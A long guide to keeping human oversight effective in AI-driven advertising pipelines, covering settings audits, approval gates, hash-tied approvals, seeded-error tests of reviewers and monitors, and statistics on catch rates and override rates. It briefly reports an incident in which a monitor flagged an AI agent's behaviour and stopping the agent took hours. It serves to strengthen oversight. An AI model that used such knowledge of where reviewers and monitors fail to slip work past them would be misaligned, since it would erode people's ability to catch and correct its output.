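| Silence treated as consent | Stops one absent person from holding up a launch | The request goes to someone on holiday | Timers, opt-out deadlines, and approvals with no person's name |
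| One-click approval of a batch | Spares people from approving 50 resized banners one by one | The reviewer looks at the first few items only | Many approvals logged in the same second |
| "Do not ask again" | Removes repeated questions about low-risk work | Permission to resize an image also covers making a new one | Each rule's scope, owner and expiry date |
| Previews that omit the final version | Avoids the cost of rendering every format | The reviewer approves a draft, or only one of several formats | Differences between the preview and the published file |
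| Changes after approval | Fits work to each screen and keeps prices current | The public sees a version that nobody approved | Edits, retries or refreshes dated later than the approval |

Batch approvals are easy to check in the log because reviewing takes time. A reviewer who approved the example campaign's ten minutes of video 40 seconds after opening it can't have watched it all. A longer gap doesn't prove that they did, since they could have left the page open without watching.

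Standing permissions can be very broad, as many were in Claude Code, so an auditor can't rely on a list of their names. In a creative pipeline, the auditor should try the riskiest action each rule permits, such as using a colour-correction permission to replace a face.

Previewing every combination can be impractical. Meta has 25 ad placements, according to PPC Land, and its programming interface previews one feature in one format at a time. An ad with three AI features could therefore need 75 previews, and the campaign's 20 assets would need 1,500. Turning off two features would cut that to 500. Few teams would review even that many, so it may be more practical to turn off any feature that can change a person, a product or a claim, and to preview the rest in the most common formats.

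### Running the audit

Reading the settings page isn't enough, because some settings matter only when somebody copies an asset, misses a deadline or changes a file. The audit should trigger those events on purpose, in a test project that can't publish:

1. Save a dated copy of every setting, including those at account level. For ads created through Meta's programming interface, software can request the final list of creative features on each one.
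2. Create a new project without changing anything, and note what is on.
3. Duplicate an approved asset and compare the copy's settings with the original's. Then edit one word of the original and check whether its settings have changed.
4. Send an asset for approval and leave the request unanswered until well after the deadline. The asset should still be waiting.
5. Approve an asset, then replace its file or trigger a retry. The pipeline should ask for approval again. If it doesn't, the approval isn't tied to a particular file.
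6. Approve a batch and check whether the log shows which items the reviewer opened.
7. For work that is already live, save what the public sees in each main format and compare it with the approved files.

For the last step, the auditor also needs the platform's reports, because someone who looks at a live ad only a few times can easily miss a change that affects under 5% of impressions. In Google's asset report, the auditor can filter for text labelled "Automatically created". According to PPC Land, Meta added a report in July 2025 that separates the performance of AI-generated image variations from that of the originals. If AI variations appear in the report for a campaign that was supposed to have none, someone should find out which setting allowed them.

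One audit won't be enough if the vendor keeps adding features. Software can save the settings every day and alert a person only when something changes, which takes much less time than checking by hand several mornings a week. If a setting changes and nobody on the team changed it, the team can send the vendor the dated copies from before and after the change to investigate.

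## Deciding which choices need a person and designing the gate

A team that lists its pipeline's choices and audits its settings will usually find more decisions than its reviewers have time to make. It then has to choose which decisions need a person and what the reviewer should see at each approval gate.

### Four tests for each choice

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list the features of a task that affect how far somebody can safely delegate it. They include how easy it is to verify the result, whether anyone can undo it, how serious a failure would be, and how far success is a matter of preference. Their example of a highly subjective task is designing a compelling logo, which typically needs a person to specify what they value. In a creative pipeline, a failure is often serious because later work builds on it, so a team can use these four tests:

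1. **Can software check for the fault?** It can compare a price with the approved price list, but it can't settle whether a joke suits the brand.
2. **Can the team reverse the choice?** It can bring back a rejected candidate if the pipeline kept the file. It can withdraw a published ad, but people will already have seen it.
3. **How much later work depends on it?** A character's face affects every shot, while a banner's file format affects one banner.
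4. **Does it express intent or taste?** If so, the standard is what the client or art director wants.

The answers lead to a simple rule:

```
if the choice expresses intent or taste:
    a person chooses between alternatives
else if it is hard to reverse, or much later work depends on it:
    software checks the result, then a person approves it
else if a tested check can find the likely faults:
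    software decides, with no human gate
else:
    a person reviews flagged items and a sample of the rest
```

The rule puts taste first because no check can settle a question of taste. But choosing nearly any image involves some taste, and nobody can compare eight versions of every banner in a large campaign. When there are too many of these choices, a person should make the ones that affect the most later work. A selector that did well in a blind comparison can make the rest.

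Splitting a task can also reduce the number of choices that need a person. *DelegateEval* (2026) summarises a principle from Tomašev and colleagues that a task whose result nobody can reliably verify should be divided until somebody can verify each part. For example, "Approve this banner" is too vague to check, but software can compare the banner's size, spelling, price and logo with a reference, which leaves the reviewer to decide whether the banner suits the campaign.

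Here is the rule applied to the main choices in the example campaign.

| Choice | Can software check it? | Can the team reverse it? | What depends on it? | Intent or taste? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message, story and look | No | Cheaply, before work starts | The whole campaign | Yes | A person, before any generation |
| Character's look | Only for obvious faults | Cheaply, before the keyframes | Up to 281 pieces | Yes | A person, from all eight candidates |
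| Wording of a product claim | Yes, against the approved text | Not once the public has seen it | Every asset that uses it | Intent | A person approves the words, and software blocks any others |
| Model for each step | Yes, against an approved list | Yes, by paying for a new generation | Usually one piece | Rarely | Software, from the approved list |
| Critic's pass mark | Yes, using known faults | Yes, if the pipeline keeps rejected files | Every asset | No | A person approves the setting and any change to it |
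| Best candidate for each of the 20 assets | No | Yes, until later work uses it | The asset and its adaptations | Yes | A person, from several alternatives |
| Resizing without cropping | Yes | Yes, before publication | Nothing | No | Software |
| Publication | Only in part | No | What the public sees | Intent | A named person, for an exact file |

In the original inventory, the reviewer only picked from a shortlist. Here, the reviewer also chooses the message and the character, which affect far more of the result. The reviewer doesn't look at resized copies.

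*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, recommends keeping a register of what the team has delegated, how much autonomy the software has, and why. It also recommends making delegated work easy to take back, because pressure for productivity tends to increase delegation over time. This is management advice rather than an experimental finding, but a team that has filled in the table already has most of the register.

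### When a human gate makes the result worse

Adding a person doesn't always improve a decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI did separately and together.

People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The table shows the second comparison, where a minus sign means the combination did worse.

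| Experiments | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People were better alone than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The AI was better alone than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does with eight candidates. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a brief or a rewritten script. Only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from creation tasks, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A newer field experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, also found gains on creative work. In it, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems,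 and individuals with AI did as well as teams without AI. The experiment had no AI-only group, so it can't show how much the people added.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show why relative skill matters. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In a bird identification task, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

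A reviewer checking a banner's dimensions is like the people looking at hotel reviews. Software can read the width and height from the file, so the reviewer can add little and may introduce mistakes. Checking 500 banners at ten seconds each would also take 83 minutes. But when the choice is a matter of taste and the goal is to pick what the art director wants, the art director's own choice is the standard, and the AI can at best match it.

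The meta-analysis is only a partial argument against extra gates. In more than 95% of the systems it covers, the person made the final decision and could overturn a correct answer from the AI. A reviewer who can only reject work that has already passed an automatic check can't let through faults that the check would have stopped. But they can reject sound work, cause delays, and use time they could spend on other tasks. The case for removing such a gate therefore depends on these drawbacks and on how little the gate may add, as in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands.

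Some routine work should therefore have no human gate, provided that the team has tested the automated check, the result is easy to undo, and nothing else depends on it. Resizing without cropping usually qualifies, but automatic cropping doesn't, because it can cut off the product or a legal notice. Even a good check finds only the kinds of fault its developers thought of, so the team still needs to sample the output and be ready to restore the gate.

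Little direct evidence supports the allocation rule. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

### Approving the brief before anything exists

Approving the brief or plan is attractive because one decision can replace many later ones. Claude Code users also rejected plans far more often than individual commands. In *Material for Thought*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) go further, arguing that people doing creative work should focus on shaping the conditions under which the AI generates, instead of judging whether each output is correct. They built a story-writing tool on this principle, but their paper doesn't test whether it leads to better stories.

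Experiments on plan review have had mixed results. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and planning trips. About half could edit the agent's plan before it ran. In one task, the plan combined two actions in one step, so the agent missed a transaction. Editing raised that plan's average quality from 2.0 to about 2.35 out of 5, and the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But three other plans were already perfect, and editing lowered their average scores to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding, and most people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible.

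An art director has an advantage over those participants, because whether a creative plan is right depends partly on what the director meant. The director can still overlook a missing step in a plan that reads well.

Asking people questions about the plan may help them notice such problems, but the evidence is weak. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with an error planted in the plan for three of them. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

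The people who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often. They did so significantly less often than the "what if" group, but the difference between them and the people who just clicked "Proceed" was not significant. Participants still rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. A further analysis in the same paper, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than no question. This study alone is not enough reason for a team to add such a question to every plan.

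It may be better to show the AI's assumptions directly, so the user can correct them before the AI generates anything. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, tested a tool from Google DeepMind that does this for images, stories and video. It draws a diagram of the scene, with solid borders around things the user asked for and dashed borders around things the AI has inferred. If the user asks for a cat's party, the AI might add a party table or a disco ball. The tool also asks short questions with three to five answers, plus a "You Decide" button, and lists settings such as lighting and camera angle.

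Eight people from the researchers' own institution, most of them in technical jobs, used the tool for 30 minutes. They then rated its effect on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change:

| What participants rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Sense of agency (feeling in charge of their actions and the results) | 4.09 |
| Control over the process | 3.89 |
| Ownership of the work | 3.22 |
| Authorship (willingness to claim public credit) | 2.75 |

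All eight participants said the questions gave them more agency than their usual tools did. They were split on ownership and authorship. One had chosen from the AI's options at every step and by the end no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted. The study had no control group, and it measured how people felt rather than whether they caught more mistakes or made better work. It supports building a prototype but doesn't show that early control works.

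In the example campaign, the plan screen could list what the orchestrator had added to the brief and show the reviewer questions about the message, the main character and the look. The reviewer could leave the smaller details to the software. A second early gate should come after the character references are made, because people often need to see an image before they know what they want. Approving the plan shouldn't count as approving anything the pipeline later makes from it.

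### Choosing before seeing the selector's favourite

At the recommend stage, the pipeline can hide the selector's recommendation until the reviewer has chosen. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think about a decision before they accept the software's answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of holding back an AI's advice with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

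The table shows what happened when the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace.

| Design | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Think-first designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Does not apply | 49% |

The think-first designs reduced the harm from bad advice but came nowhere near removing it. They also kept the benefit of good advice. Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with these designs, 56% when they saw the advice immediately, and 42% with no AI. The three think-first designs didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that choosing first works better than a short wait.

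Participants found the think-first designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, though those two differences could be due to chance. In general, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A team that picks the review screen its reviewers prefer could therefore choose the one that least helps them catch the AI's mistakes.

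Later research gives more reasons to hide the orchestrator's favourite. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that a recommendation made people more willing to accept without making them better at telling correct from incorrect. In *AI Can Enhance Creativity in Social Networks* (2024), people rated the same idea as slightly more novel when the system had recommended its author. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three think-first designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

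The team should also be careful about showing the selector's reasons. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. An arrow pointing to a sixth finger meets that condition, but a paragraph on why a candidate feels "premium" doesn't. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 innovations, some with AI recommendations and some with written reasons as well. They report evidence that the reasons may have led people to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI*, a review of product innovation research by De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), recommends withholding the AI's reasons when people screen ideas.

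For the campaign's 20 main assets, the screen could show the candidates in random order without scores and save the reviewer's choice before revealing the selector's. If the two differ, the reviewer can look again and change their choice, and the log keeps both answers. If they match, the reviewer moves on. This step is probably worthwhile for these assets, but not for resized copies.

### Real alternatives, shown together and in time

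A team needs to see alternatives before it narrows its options. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 teams of three had 40 minutes to design product proposals. Some could use a language model for the 15 minutes they spent collecting ideas, and others only for the next 15, when they were supposed to select and develop the best ones. Experts rated the late group's work 0.62 standard deviations less creative, even though both groups used the model about equally often.

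Teams with early access to AI narrowed about 20 ideas to fewer than three. Teams with late access started selecting from about four ideas, then asked the model for more and added new ones with little comparison. The late-access teams submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but the proposals weren't detectably more creative. Some of the late text went into a submission without ever appearing in the team's chat. The teams knew that quantity would count towards their score, so they had a reason to keep extra ideas. Still, a reviewer who rejects a clip near the deadline could similarly accept the first replacement with little comparison.

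The team should therefore compare a late replacement with the best earlier candidates. An AI judge may not detect it if the team skips this step. The judgments of a panel of ten language models reflected the benefit of having AI in the experiment, but not the cost of having it late.

The alternatives also need to differ in ways the reviewer cares about, because the selector's top three may be almost the same image. One untested option is to show, without labels, the selector's first choice, a high-scoring candidate that looks different, and a random one from those that passed the fault checks. De Freitas and colleagues advise putting ideas into a common format before people score them, because polished presentation can raise scores regardless of quality. In a creative pipeline, that means showing every candidate at the same size and stage of finish.

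Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews the whole batch. A reviewer could look at all six keyframes for a video beside the approved character, which would make a changed face easier to spot. Putting the 20 chosen assets on one sheet would show whether most of them have the same sunset look. The reviewer still needs to approve or reject each item separately.

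Before any of this reaches the reviewer, software should remove faults that don't need human judgement:

- **Size:** compare the file's dimensions, length and format with the order.
- **Spelling:** read the text in the image or video and compare it with the approved copy, including names and prices.
- **Product accuracy:** compare the product with reference photographs, looking for changed parts, colours and logos.

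The first check is close to certain. The second can fail on stylised lettering, and the third relies on a vision model that may miss small changes or flag a harmless shadow. The team should test all three on known faults and send uncertain cases to a person. If the checker rejects something, the reviewer should still be able to see the file and the reason.

### Tying an approval to one exact file

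An approval should apply to one exact file and lapse if the file changes. An approval attached only to a name such as "Spring banner 4" can remain in place after a retry, a new crop or a rewritten headline. Software can prevent this by tying each approval to a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel and saving the file will almost certainly change the code.

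```
when a person approves a file:
    save its hash, the person's name, the time and the permitted uses

before publication:
    if there is no approval:               stop and ask
    if the file's hash has changed:        cancel the approval, stop and ask
    if this use is not permitted:          stop and ask
    otherwise:                             publish

if nobody answers by the deadline:
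    keep the file on hold and alert a named deputy
```

The reviewer must be able to open the same file that the system will publish. If the screen shows a thumbnail but the record contains the hash of a full video, the record identifies the full video as approved even though the reviewer may not have watched it. The approval should also specify the permitted uses, because a client might approve a picture for a website but not for a billboard.

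Saving an image in another format or size changes its hash even if the picture looks identical, so a strict hash check would require a new approval for each copy. The team can avoid this by approving a short list of changes in advance, such as resizing without cropping. Software then makes the copy from the approved file, checks it, and records the copy's hash under the original approval. Any other change needs a person's approval.

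The pipeline should never treat silence as approval. If an ad has to run at five o'clock and nobody has answered, the pipeline can use an older asset already approved for the purpose or leave the space empty. Either option may cost money, so the team should name a deputy before the campaign starts and give that person enough time to review the ad. No known experiment has measured how much either safeguard helps in creative work. They are design requirements that would stop specific failures, such as a late retry replacing an approved clip, but they can't stop an advertising platform from altering the ad after upload.

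### Spending two hours on 500 assets

Adding friction to approvals wastes time when the volume of work is high. Suppose the team adapts the campaign's 20 assets for 25 markets, and the reviewer has two hours to approve all 500 versions. A compulsory 30-second wait before each approval would take more than four hours by itself.

The reviewer's two hours allow about 14 seconds per asset. That may be enough to notice an ugly still image, but it isn't enough to watch a 30-second video. If the pipeline sends only 40 assets to review, the reviewer has three minutes for each. Adding a 30-second wait to each of those reviews would take 20 minutes in total, so the team has time for friction if it limits it to a few decisions.

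Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They relate this to the "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They say the answer depends on the task, so there is no standard number of assets a person can review per hour.

Time pressure may also make errors worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of people analysing medical tissue images, about 7% of consultations were clear cases of automation bias. Time pressure didn't make these cases more frequent, but it seemed to make people follow the AI's wrong answers more closely. This finding is tentative because the sample had few such cases.

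MIT Solve, which runs an annual competition for social projects, has used this kind of triage. Its paper *Did AI Get It Right?* describes how an AI tool estimated each application's chance of passing the first screening and sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff had to decide only on the applications marked "To Review".

Triage is better than skimming only if the rule that picks the 40 assets to review is good enough. Suppose 20 of the 500 assets are faulty, and the reviewer catches 40% of the faults when spending 14 seconds on each asset and 90% when spending three minutes (all invented figures).

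| How the reviewer spends two hours | Faulty assets the reviewer sees | Faults stopped | Faults published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds on each of 500 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Three minutes on each of 40, with a rule that finds 80% of faulty assets | 16 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| Three minutes on each of 40, with a rule that finds 30% | 6 | 5.4 | 14.6 |
| Three minutes on each of 40 chosen at random | 1.6 | 1.4 | 18.6 |

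With these figures, the rule must find at least 45% of the faulty assets to beat skimming. The team can replace the invented numbers with its own after testing its reviewers and checks. If 20 of the 40 places go to the original assets, whose faults would spread to every adaptation, only 20 remain for flagged assets.

The rule also shouldn't look only for what reviewers rejected in the past. De Freitas and colleagues support combining AI ratings with earlier expert ratings to pick out submissions that need careful review, but they warn that a system trained on a panel's past decisions can copy the panel's biases on a larger scale. For example, a rule trained on a creative team's rejected images might flag unusual work and pass dull work.

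The drawback is that no person looks at the other 460 assets before publication, except any the team samples. Their quality depends on the selector, the automatic checks and that sampling. The campaign record should therefore state that a person reviewed 40 assets and that software approved the rest under rules the team had accepted.

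## Checking that reviewers still catch faults

A campaign record can show that a person approved 40 assets, but not whether that person would have noticed a fault in them. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found this problem in recruitment. Employers said their hiring managers looked at AI scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who advanced. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In practice, the software had rejected these candidates, even if a human decision was on file.

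An experiment with programmers suggests that managers can't reliably tell whether reviewers still catch faults from how confident or busy those reviewers are.

### Confident, busy and wrong

In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic tests that participants had to run before submitting their work. In the last two, the code failed those tests and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

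Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 79% of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but much of it could not have exposed the defect.

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
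|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. In one task, the program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, a reviewer could watch an advertisement three times and miss a wrong price if they never checked it against the price list.

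Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A log that counts clicks and keystrokes could therefore make a careful reviewer look idle.

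A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades quickly and can't be used to estimate how quickly.

The success rate also rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Feedback, practice or both may have helped. Success rates varied even more with the choice of defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

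### Five checks to run together

No known study has tested a complete monitoring procedure for creative review. A team could start with these five checks, which cover one another's weaknesses:

1. **Seeded errors:** plant known faults in the review queue and calculate the catch rate, the share that the reviewer stops.
2. **Blind re-selection:** for a sample of approved assets, show the approved version beside a randomly chosen reject, without labels, and ask which one the reviewer would use.
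3. **Second review:** have another person check a random sample without seeing the first decision. Include assets that only software approved.
4. **Overrides:** record each one with its reason, as the ICO's *Human review* recommends, and compare the rates by reviewer and by hour.
5. **Review time:** compare the time spent on each asset with its length and difficulty.

Blind re-selection tests preference, so it is the check to use for taste. It works like the blind comparison used to test the selector, except that a person has already approved one of the two images. If reviewers prefer the approved version only about half the time, their approvals are probably a poor guide to what they like. But the result is also near half when the candidates are almost identical, in which case the choice hardly matters. Allowing ties helps separate the two cases. The team should also wait a few weeks or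 use a different reviewer, because people may remember what they approved.

### Planting faults that resemble real ones

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the security officer spots them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one airport spotted 88% of the inserted items. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

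*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for companies that use AI agents in their research. The company would plant flaws throughout the agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. A creative team needs to plant some faults before its automatic check, to test the whole process, and some after it, to test the reviewer. If all the faults are planted before the check, a good check will stop most of them and the team will learn little about the reviewer.

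Unrealistic seeds can spoil the test. Fifty-one security officers rated 600 of the airport's images and judged that 34% had visible signs of editing or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A reviewer could learn to spot a badly pasted sixth finger without getting better at noticing the ones the pipeline generates. Faults that the pipeline produced in earlier campaigns make better seeds, so the team should keep them.

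Seeded faults can also be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in research papers. AI models found the first set so easily that the results couldn't be used to tell the models apart. Making harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a key measure was calculated. The equivalent in an advertisement might be a missing legal notice, which reviewers may overlook more easily than something that looks wrong.

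Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a catch rate applies only to the kinds of fault in the test. Because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault, they also recommend counting false alarms. To do this, the team needs to include some assets that two people have already checked and found sound.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to search for two rare shapes and added displays that contained one or the other. In one experiment, detection of the shape they planted more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. If creative review works the same way, planting misspellings may make reviewers better at finding misspellings but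 not altered faces. The improvement may also disappear if the seeding stops.

People also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how many real flaws reviewers catch. A creative team should assume its own measured catch rate is too high as well.

### Keeping the seeds out of the campaign

A seeded error that reaches the public is a real error, and possibly an expensive one if it is a false price. Relying on the reviewer to stop it would defeat the purpose of the test, so the publishing system needs its own block:

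```
before any file is published or used in a later step:
    if the file is a seed, or was made from a seed:
        block it, whatever the reviewer decided
        record the decision as a test result
        put the real asset back in the review queue

when the campaign closes:
    account for every seed and every copy of a seed
    if any are missing: hold publication and find them
```

The rule has to cover files made from a seed, because a resized copy has a different hash and a seeded keyframe could be turned into a faulty clip. Before planting any seeds, the team should test the block with a harmless marked file in a project that can't publish. It should also keep seeds out of the selector's training data and out of anything it sends to a client for approval.

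Reviewers should learn the result soon after each decision. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, particularly for misses, because it shows people what they overlooked and may keep them motivated.

### What 15 out of 20 tells you

Suppose a reviewer catches 15 of 20 seeded errors. The catch rate is 75%, but another 20 seeds could easily give a different result. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating the uncertainty in a proportion, gives:

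```
p = 15 / 20 = 0.75     n = 20     z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

middle     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                      = 0.71
half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)     = 0.18

95% interval = 0.53 to 0.89
```

The reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. The team can conclude that the reviewer probably catches more than half of faults like these, but not that the reviewer is better than a colleague who caught 12. If the reviewer had caught 60 out of 80 faults, the range would narrow to between 65% and 83%.

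Collecting that many results takes time. If one item in 20 is a seed, the example campaign, with 20 approvals, includes about one. The ten-market version, with 200 approvals, includes about ten, so 20 seeds take two campaigns. A small team can combine results across reviewers to assess the process as a whole, or hold a separate test session, though reviewers will then know they are being tested.

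A different calculation applies to work that nobody reviews. Suppose the team takes a random sample of 60 assets that software approved and finds no faults. If the true fault rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no faults only 4.6% of the time:

```
chance of no faults in 60 = (1 − 0.05)^60 = 0.046
```

If a sample of 60 assets contains no faulty ones, the team can be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below 5%. This limit is roughly three divided by the sample size (3/60). In the 25-market campaign, where software alone approved 460 assets, about 20 could still be faulty after a clean sample of 60. Lowering the limit to 1% would take a clean sample of about 300.

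This assumes that whoever checks the sample finds every fault in it. If they catch only 75%, the limit for a clean sample of 60 rises from about 4.9% to 6.5%. The people who check samples therefore need to be tested with seeded errors too. The sample must also be random, because choosing assets that look suspicious or are at the top of the folder would invalidate the calculation.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

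Reviewers may override the selector less often because it has improved or because they have stopped looking. The invented figures below, for 200 assets, show how both could produce the same log. They include only overrides that stop a fault, not those made for taste.

| | At first | Later, with a better selector | Later, with a less attentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty assets that reach the reviewer | 20 | 7 | 20 |
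| Overrides | 18, or 9% | 6, or 3% | 6, or 3% |
| Faults published | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Expected catches from 20 seeded errors | 18 | 17 | 6 |

The override rate is 3% in both of the later cases, but one team publishes a single faulty asset and the other publishes 14. Only an independent test, such as seeding or a second review, can show this difference.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a system known to make mistakes isn't reviewing its output. If a second person finds faults in 10% of a random sample of the selector's picks, but the regular reviewer stops only 3%, then about 7% of all picks are faulty and still getting through.

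Comparisons between reviewers can be unfair if one gets posters full of small print and another gets plain product shots. Assigning assets at random avoids this. A high override rate isn't necessarily good, since a reviewer can raise it by rejecting sound work.

Rates by hour are also hard to interpret, as research on radiologists shows, because a falling flag rate can mean fewer false alarms as well as fading attention. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) analysed more than 170,000 cases from an English screening centre. Readers' recall rate, the share of women they called back for further tests, was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, which covered 360 experts and more than a million women, found that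 cancer detection didn't fall over the course of 200 women's mammograms after a break, while speed and accuracy improved.

Long shifts may still be a problem. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review of the research, describes a study of ten trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Their first reading differed in a major way from the final one in 2% of cases from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A creative team can find out when its own reviewers miss more faults by seeding the same mix of errors into each hour of the day.

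Review time can expose an impossibly quick review, as with batch approvals, but it can't prove that anyone looked. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time rises with the complexity of the work, and treat flat times as a possible sign of waning attention. But an expert may quickly spot a fault that a novice never finds.

The team should also measure how long it takes to act on a problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the agent took another two and a half hours. Similarly, when a reviewer spots a fault in a live advertisement, the public will keep seeing the advertisement until somebody takes it down.

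### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer catches 70% of faults and a second catches 70% independently, both miss 9%, so together they catch 91%. Cymek (2024) uses this example in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* to explain why organisations use a second inspector, but notes that two people who work together are rarely independent.

Cymek tested this with images that simulated breast screening. Neither the first nor the second inspectors appeared to make less effort than people working alone when the second couldn't see what the first had marked. Second inspectors who could see the marks spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors did. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments, so a second reviewer who sees the first decision can still help, but hiding that decision gives the team a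 better test of the first reviewer.

Two blind reviews can also give a rough catch rate without any planted faults. Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 faults in a sample, the other finds ten, and eight are the same. The first reviewer caught eight of the second's ten, which suggests that the first catches 80% of faults and that the sample contains 15 (12 divided by 0.8). Together they found 14, so they both missed about one. The estimated catch rate is too high if they tend to miss the same kinds of fault, as colleagues with the same training may. Planted faults can reveal some of those shared blind spots.

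### When to take back control

The team should decide in advance what result will make it take a choice back from the software, because the pressure to keep going will be strongest mid-campaign. The ICO recommends documenting the sample size and acceptable error rate, and suggests manual review as one option if automated decisions fall below the agreed level.

These thresholds are examples, and a team whose mistakes are more costly should make them stricter.

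| Test | Result that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Any check of work that software approved | One serious fault, such as a wrong price or an altered person | Return that type of asset from proceed to pick at once |
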